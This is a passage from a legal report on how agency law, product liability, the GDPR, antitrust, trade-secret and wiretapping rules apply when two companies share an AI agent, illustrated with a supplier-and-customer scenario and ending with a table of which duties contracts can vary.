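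Kolt goes further and argues that agents should consider wider social interests as well as their users'. Desai and Riedl reply that weighing many parties' interests can leave an agent unable to act unless somebody decides whose preferences count. Alder and Birch would have this problem on day 31, even though they are only two parties.

If the software is not the legal agent, one of the companies may be. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a literary agency that uses AI to approach publishers for new authors. The author's relationship is with the agency, which should take full responsibility for what its software does. By the same reasoning, a vendor that agreed to act for Alder and Birch, under their control, could owe both of them a broker's duties. An ordinary contract to supply software would probably not create those duties. If Birch hosted the joint agent and agreed to act for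 Alder through it, Birch could owe Alder loyalty while bargaining against it over the price. The companies should therefore state in their contract whether the host acts for anyone but itself.

### Promises and injuries to outsiders

Under the Restatement, a human agent can bind a principal in two ways. The agent has *actual authority* when the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the agent to act. The agent has *apparent authority* when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority because of something the principal said or did. A broker who knew that Birch forbids unapproved dates would have no actual authority to promise 14 March. Birch might still be bound if it had presented the broker to Alder as the person to ask about deliveries. But Alder could hardly rely on the promise if Birch had told Alder's staff that only a manager can confirm a date.

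Courts can reach similar results for software without calling it an agent. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviews what they do. Desai and Riedl recount a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this in 2024. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but Birch should not expect to avoid liability for a promise by blaming its software.

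Outsiders also need to know whom an agent represents. A human agent who does not reveal the principal's identity normally becomes a party to the contract, so the outsider has somebody to sue. Software cannot become a party. If the joint agent books a crane for Alder, it should tell the crane company that it is acting for Alder alone. Otherwise the company might bill Birch.

Physical injuries raise the stakes. Suppose the agent gives a crane operator the wrong weight for a load, and the crane tips over and injures somebody. The error might come from Alder's drawing, from Birch's instruction to answer without checking, or from the vendor's model. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, set out how American courts might respond:

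- If a court treats the agent as a product, the manufacturer may be liable for a defect however careful it was.
- If a court treats it as a service, the provider is usually liable only if it was careless.
- A company that deploys the agent may be liable for choosing or supervising it carelessly.
- If nobody can separate the causes, a court may hold each company liable for the whole loss.

Gabison and Xian think that an agent becomes more like a service as its autonomy increases, and that a company might then be liable for the agent's mistakes much as an employer is for an employee's. They acknowledge that many scholars prefer product liability, because users can rarely detect or fix a defect. Contracts can divide the cost among the companies, but an agreement between Alder and Birch to share it equally would not reduce what the injured person could claim from either. The EU's 2024 Product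 Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and prevents manufacturers from using contracts to exclude liability to injured people.

### Who is responsible for personal data

Alder's engineers write in the channel under their own names, so their messages are personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects. The regulation covers any information relating to an identifiable person. A drawing of a bracket, or the figure of 82 euros, would normally fall outside it. The GDPR divides responsibility among three roles:

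- **Controller (Article 4(7)):** a person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, alone or with others.
- **Processor (Articles 4(8) and 28):** one that processes the data on a controller's behalf, under a contract and on the controller's documented instructions.
- **Joint controllers (Article 26):** two or more controllers that decide the purposes and means together. They must agree who will carry out which duties, and make the essence of that agreement available to the people whose data they use.

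These roles depend on what each organisation does, so a contract cannot turn a controller into a processor by calling it one. An agent's autonomy does not change the roles either. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, treats an agent as a means of processing data, and the organisation that chose the agent remains responsible for that processing. A vendor that provides the agent as a service is normally a processor. The British regulator, the ICO, also holds organisations responsible for the agents they deploy, but warns that roles may be hard to determine when many suppliers are involved.

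Alder and Birch are probably separate controllers if each has its own agent and uses the channel's messages for its own purposes. They would probably become joint controllers by commissioning a joint agent, since they would decide together what it does with people's messages and how long it remembers them. Three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how easily this can happen, and where joint responsibility stops:

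- In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a company that ran a Facebook page was a joint controller with Facebook of visitors' data. It had helped to set the criteria for Facebook's visitor statistics, although it received them only in anonymous form.
- In *Fashion ID* (2019), a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.
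- In *IAB Europe* (2024), an advertising association could be a joint controller because of the rules it set for recording people's choices about advertising, even without direct access to the data.

Alder could therefore share responsibility for Birch's agent if Alder helped decide what the agent would record about people, even if it never saw the notes. By the reasoning in *Fashion ID*, Birch alone would be responsible for any messages it later copied into its archive for its own purposes.

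Lawyers disagree about whether vendors should share this responsibility. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* suggests that regulators and courts could find joint control among developers, deployers and intermediaries, which would make each partly responsible. This would be reasonable if a vendor used the channel's messages to train its own models, because it would be pursuing its own purpose. It is harder to justify for a vendor that only stores and processes messages as its customers instruct.

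Joint controllers can divide their GDPR duties between them, but under Article 26(3) an Alder engineer can exercise rights such as access and erasure against either one. Under Article 82, each controller responsible for harmful processing is liable to the injured person for the entire damage. A controller that pays full compensation can then recover the others' shares from them.

The GDPR applies to Alder because Alder is in Germany. It may not apply directly to Birch, since Article 3 covers companies outside the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. But Alder needs a lawful way to transfer its staff's data to the United States. One option is standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission, which would impose data protection duties on Birch.

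### When two controllers give the vendor conflicting instructions

On day 31, Alder tells the vendor to delete the engineers' messages, and Birch tells it to keep them. Articles 28 and 29 of the GDPR generally allow a processor to act only on a controller's instructions. Storage and erasure both count as processing, so the vendor needs an instruction for either. The GDPR does not specify which controller's instruction prevails. If the vendor chose for its own reasons, it might become a controller under Article 28(10), with a controller's liabilities.

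The vendor should therefore tell both companies about the conflict immediately. Until they resolve it, locking the messages is probably safest, but only briefly, since continued storage may itself be unlawful. Under Article 5(1)(e), nobody may keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, subject to narrow exceptions such as research. Birch might need to keep a message for three years if an engineer used it to accept a delivery, but it is unlikely to need one about lunch for that long. If the vendor believes that an instruction breaches EU or national data protection law, Article 28 requires it to inform the controller immediately.

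Alder and Birch can prevent most of these conflicts by keeping separate copies as separate controllers, or by naming one person who may instruct the vendor for both. When the service ends, Article 28 requires the vendor to delete or return the data, as the controller chooses. The vendor may keep a copy only if EU or member-state law requires it, so an American records rule would not justify keeping one.

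The AEPD also advises controllers to document where the data goes and what role each recipient has. It warns against letting an agent give consent automatically without some form of control. The joint agent should not, for example, accept another service's terms that allow that service to reuse the engineers' messages.

### When competitors share an agent

Alder and Birch are customer and supplier, so their price negotiations do not normally raise concerns about competitors coordinating. That changes if Birch and a rival parts maker use the same pricing agent. If the agent learns from the rival's confidential quotes that the rival is about to raise its prices, and advises Birch that it can safely ask Alder for 95 euros, Birch benefits from the rival's secret without seeing it.

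The US Justice Department made a similar allegation against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to its complaint, the software used confidential information from competing landlords to set rents, and had features designed to limit price cuts. In a related filing against the landlord Willow Bridge, the department argued that the landlords had agreed to align their prices by licensing software that RealPage trained and ran on their confidential data, and that they understood the likely effect. On this theory, competitors can break section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, without speaking to one another.

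RealPage settled with the department, and MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May. RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. It also may not discuss pricing strategies based on confidential data with landlords, or help them to do so. The court later entered a judgment against another landlord, LivCor, as Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports. The department filed its proposed settlement with Willow Bridge on 6 July 2026, and WSOC-TV reported that the wider litigation was continuing. The judgments indicate what the government will challenge, but they do not establish that its theory is correct, because these defendants settled.

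One proposed judgment against a landlord also bars its software from pooling confidential data across properties with different owners. Competitors that share an agent could adopt the same safeguard by keeping a separate memory for each company and not training the agent on their combined confidential prices. Removing the companies' names would not be enough if the agent could still use the figures to recommend what each should charge.

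Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a limit on online discounts. The Court of Justice held that a national court could presume that any agency that knew of the message had taken part in the coordination. An agency could rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the matter or producing other evidence. If a shared agent tells Birch about a rival's planned prices, Birch should therefore object in writing and get legal advice.

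### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

A company that shares a secret carelessly may lose legal protection for it. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if it has value because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive has a similar test. A company usually meets these tests when it shares a secret with a partner under a confidentiality agreement, but may not if the recipient owes no duty of confidence.

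Whether another company's AI agent can receive such a disclosure appears unsettled in both places. The answer probably depends on where the agent reads the information. If Alder posts a drawing in a channel it shares with Birch, it has already disclosed the drawing to Birch's people, and Birch's agent adds little except another copy and perhaps access by the vendor. If Alder lets Birch's agent into a private folder, that access may itself be the disclosure, since Birch could then ask the agent what the folder contains.

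Agency law provides an argument for treating what the agent knows as known to Birch. The American Law Institute reports that an American appeals court, citing section 5.03 of the Restatement, said that what an agent learns in its work generally counts as known to its principal. The same section makes an exception when the agent owes somebody else a duty not to tell the principal. A joint agent that had promised to keep Alder's budget from Birch would fit that exception if it were human. A court might apply the same reasoning to software, but Alder would be unwise to rely on this.

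Confidentiality agreements often let the recipient share information with its "representatives", a term that may include employees, advisers and agents. RedMonk's *IANAL agent edition* (2024), a blog post prompted by such an agreement, asks whether an AI agent counts as a contractual agent. If courts adopt the Restatement's view, the word "agents" may not cover the software. Even if it does, the software's vendor might be an unauthorised recipient.

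Alder and Birch can avoid the argument by agreeing that an AI agent's access to a secret counts as disclosure to the company that controls the agent. Their agreement should also name the vendors that may process secrets, bar those vendors from training models on the secrets, and require both companies to delete the agent's notes as well as the original files.

### What courts have decided about AI meeting assistants

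Lawsuits over AI meeting assistants address whether the vendor is just a tool of the person who switched the assistant on or a third party listening in. That question is related to whether a company has lost a trade secret, but the lawsuits do not settle that because they concern the privacy of the people speaking.

Otter.ai sells a service that records and transcribes meetings. People who said it had recorded them without everyone's consent sued the company in a federal court in California. Otter.ai argued that it merely provided a service at the direction of the account holder or host. In August 2026, the court let claims proceed under California and federal wiretapping laws and under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as voiceprints. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter.ai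 kept conversations and used them to develop its own products, which made it plausible to treat the company as an eavesdropper under California law. The court dismissed the claims about unauthorised computer access. It also found that some plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

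The ruling only allows the case to continue, and the plaintiffs still have to prove what they allege. Other courts have gone both ways at this early stage:

- In August 2025, a judge in the same Californian district let claims proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI takes restaurants' telephone orders. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that the judge asked whether the vendor was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. The alternative approach would treat the vendor as an extension of the restaurant.
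- In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim against the telephone platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the claim relied only on the federal Wiretap Act. That law generally allows recording if one participant consents, while California's law generally requires everyone's consent for confidential conversations.

A lawsuit filed in July 2026 concerns Granola, which captures sound directly from a user's computer. In *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, Barnes & Thornburg considers Granola's position on notice weaker than Otter.ai's, because Otter.ai at least sends a visible bot to the meeting.

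Before using an assistant in calls with Alder, Birch should tell everyone on the call and get their consent. Birch's consent as a company does not count as consent from an Alder engineer on the call. Birch should also choose a vendor whose contract and software prevent it from using the recordings for its own purposes, because the judge in ConverseNow considered what the vendor was able to do. These rulings may not apply to an agent that reads stored messages in a channel, because the wiretapping claims concern intercepting live conversations.

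### What the companies can change by contract

The table shows how far Alder and Birch can alter these duties. The rows on loyalty, confidentiality and withdrawal describe the duties of a human agent or a company acting as one.

| Duty or right | Source and jurisdiction | Can the companies vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, and not acting for an adverse party | Restatement of Agency, sections 8.01 and 8.03 (US) | Yes, with informed consent to a specific transaction or an expected type |
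| Keeping a principal's information confidential | Restatement, section 8.05 (US) | Yes, with the same kind of consent |
| Good faith and fair dealing towards both principals | Restatement, section 8.06 (US) | No; consent to dual agency does not remove them |
| A principal's power to withdraw the agent's authority | Restatement, section 3.10 (US) | No, with narrow exceptions such as authority given as security |
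| Who is a controller or processor | GDPR, Article 4 (EU) | No; it depends on what each organisation does |
| Division of work between joint controllers | GDPR, Article 26 (EU) | Yes, but people can exercise their rights against either controller |
| Processor's duty to follow documented instructions | GDPR, Articles 28 and 29 (EU) | No, but the controllers can agree who gives the instructions |
| Limits on how long to keep personal data | GDPR, Article 5 (EU) | No; the companies can only choose a shorter period |
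| Not coordinating prices with competitors | Sherman Act, section 1 (US); Article 101 of the EU treaty | No |
| Who may see trade secrets | Confidentiality agreement; Defend Trade Secrets Act (US); Trade Secrets Directive (EU) | Yes, but the owner must still take reasonable steps to protect them |
| Consent to recording a confidential call | California Invasion of Privacy Act | No; each participant has to consent |
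| Compensation for people injured by a defective product | Product Liability Directive (EU) | No; the companies can only divide the cost among themselves |
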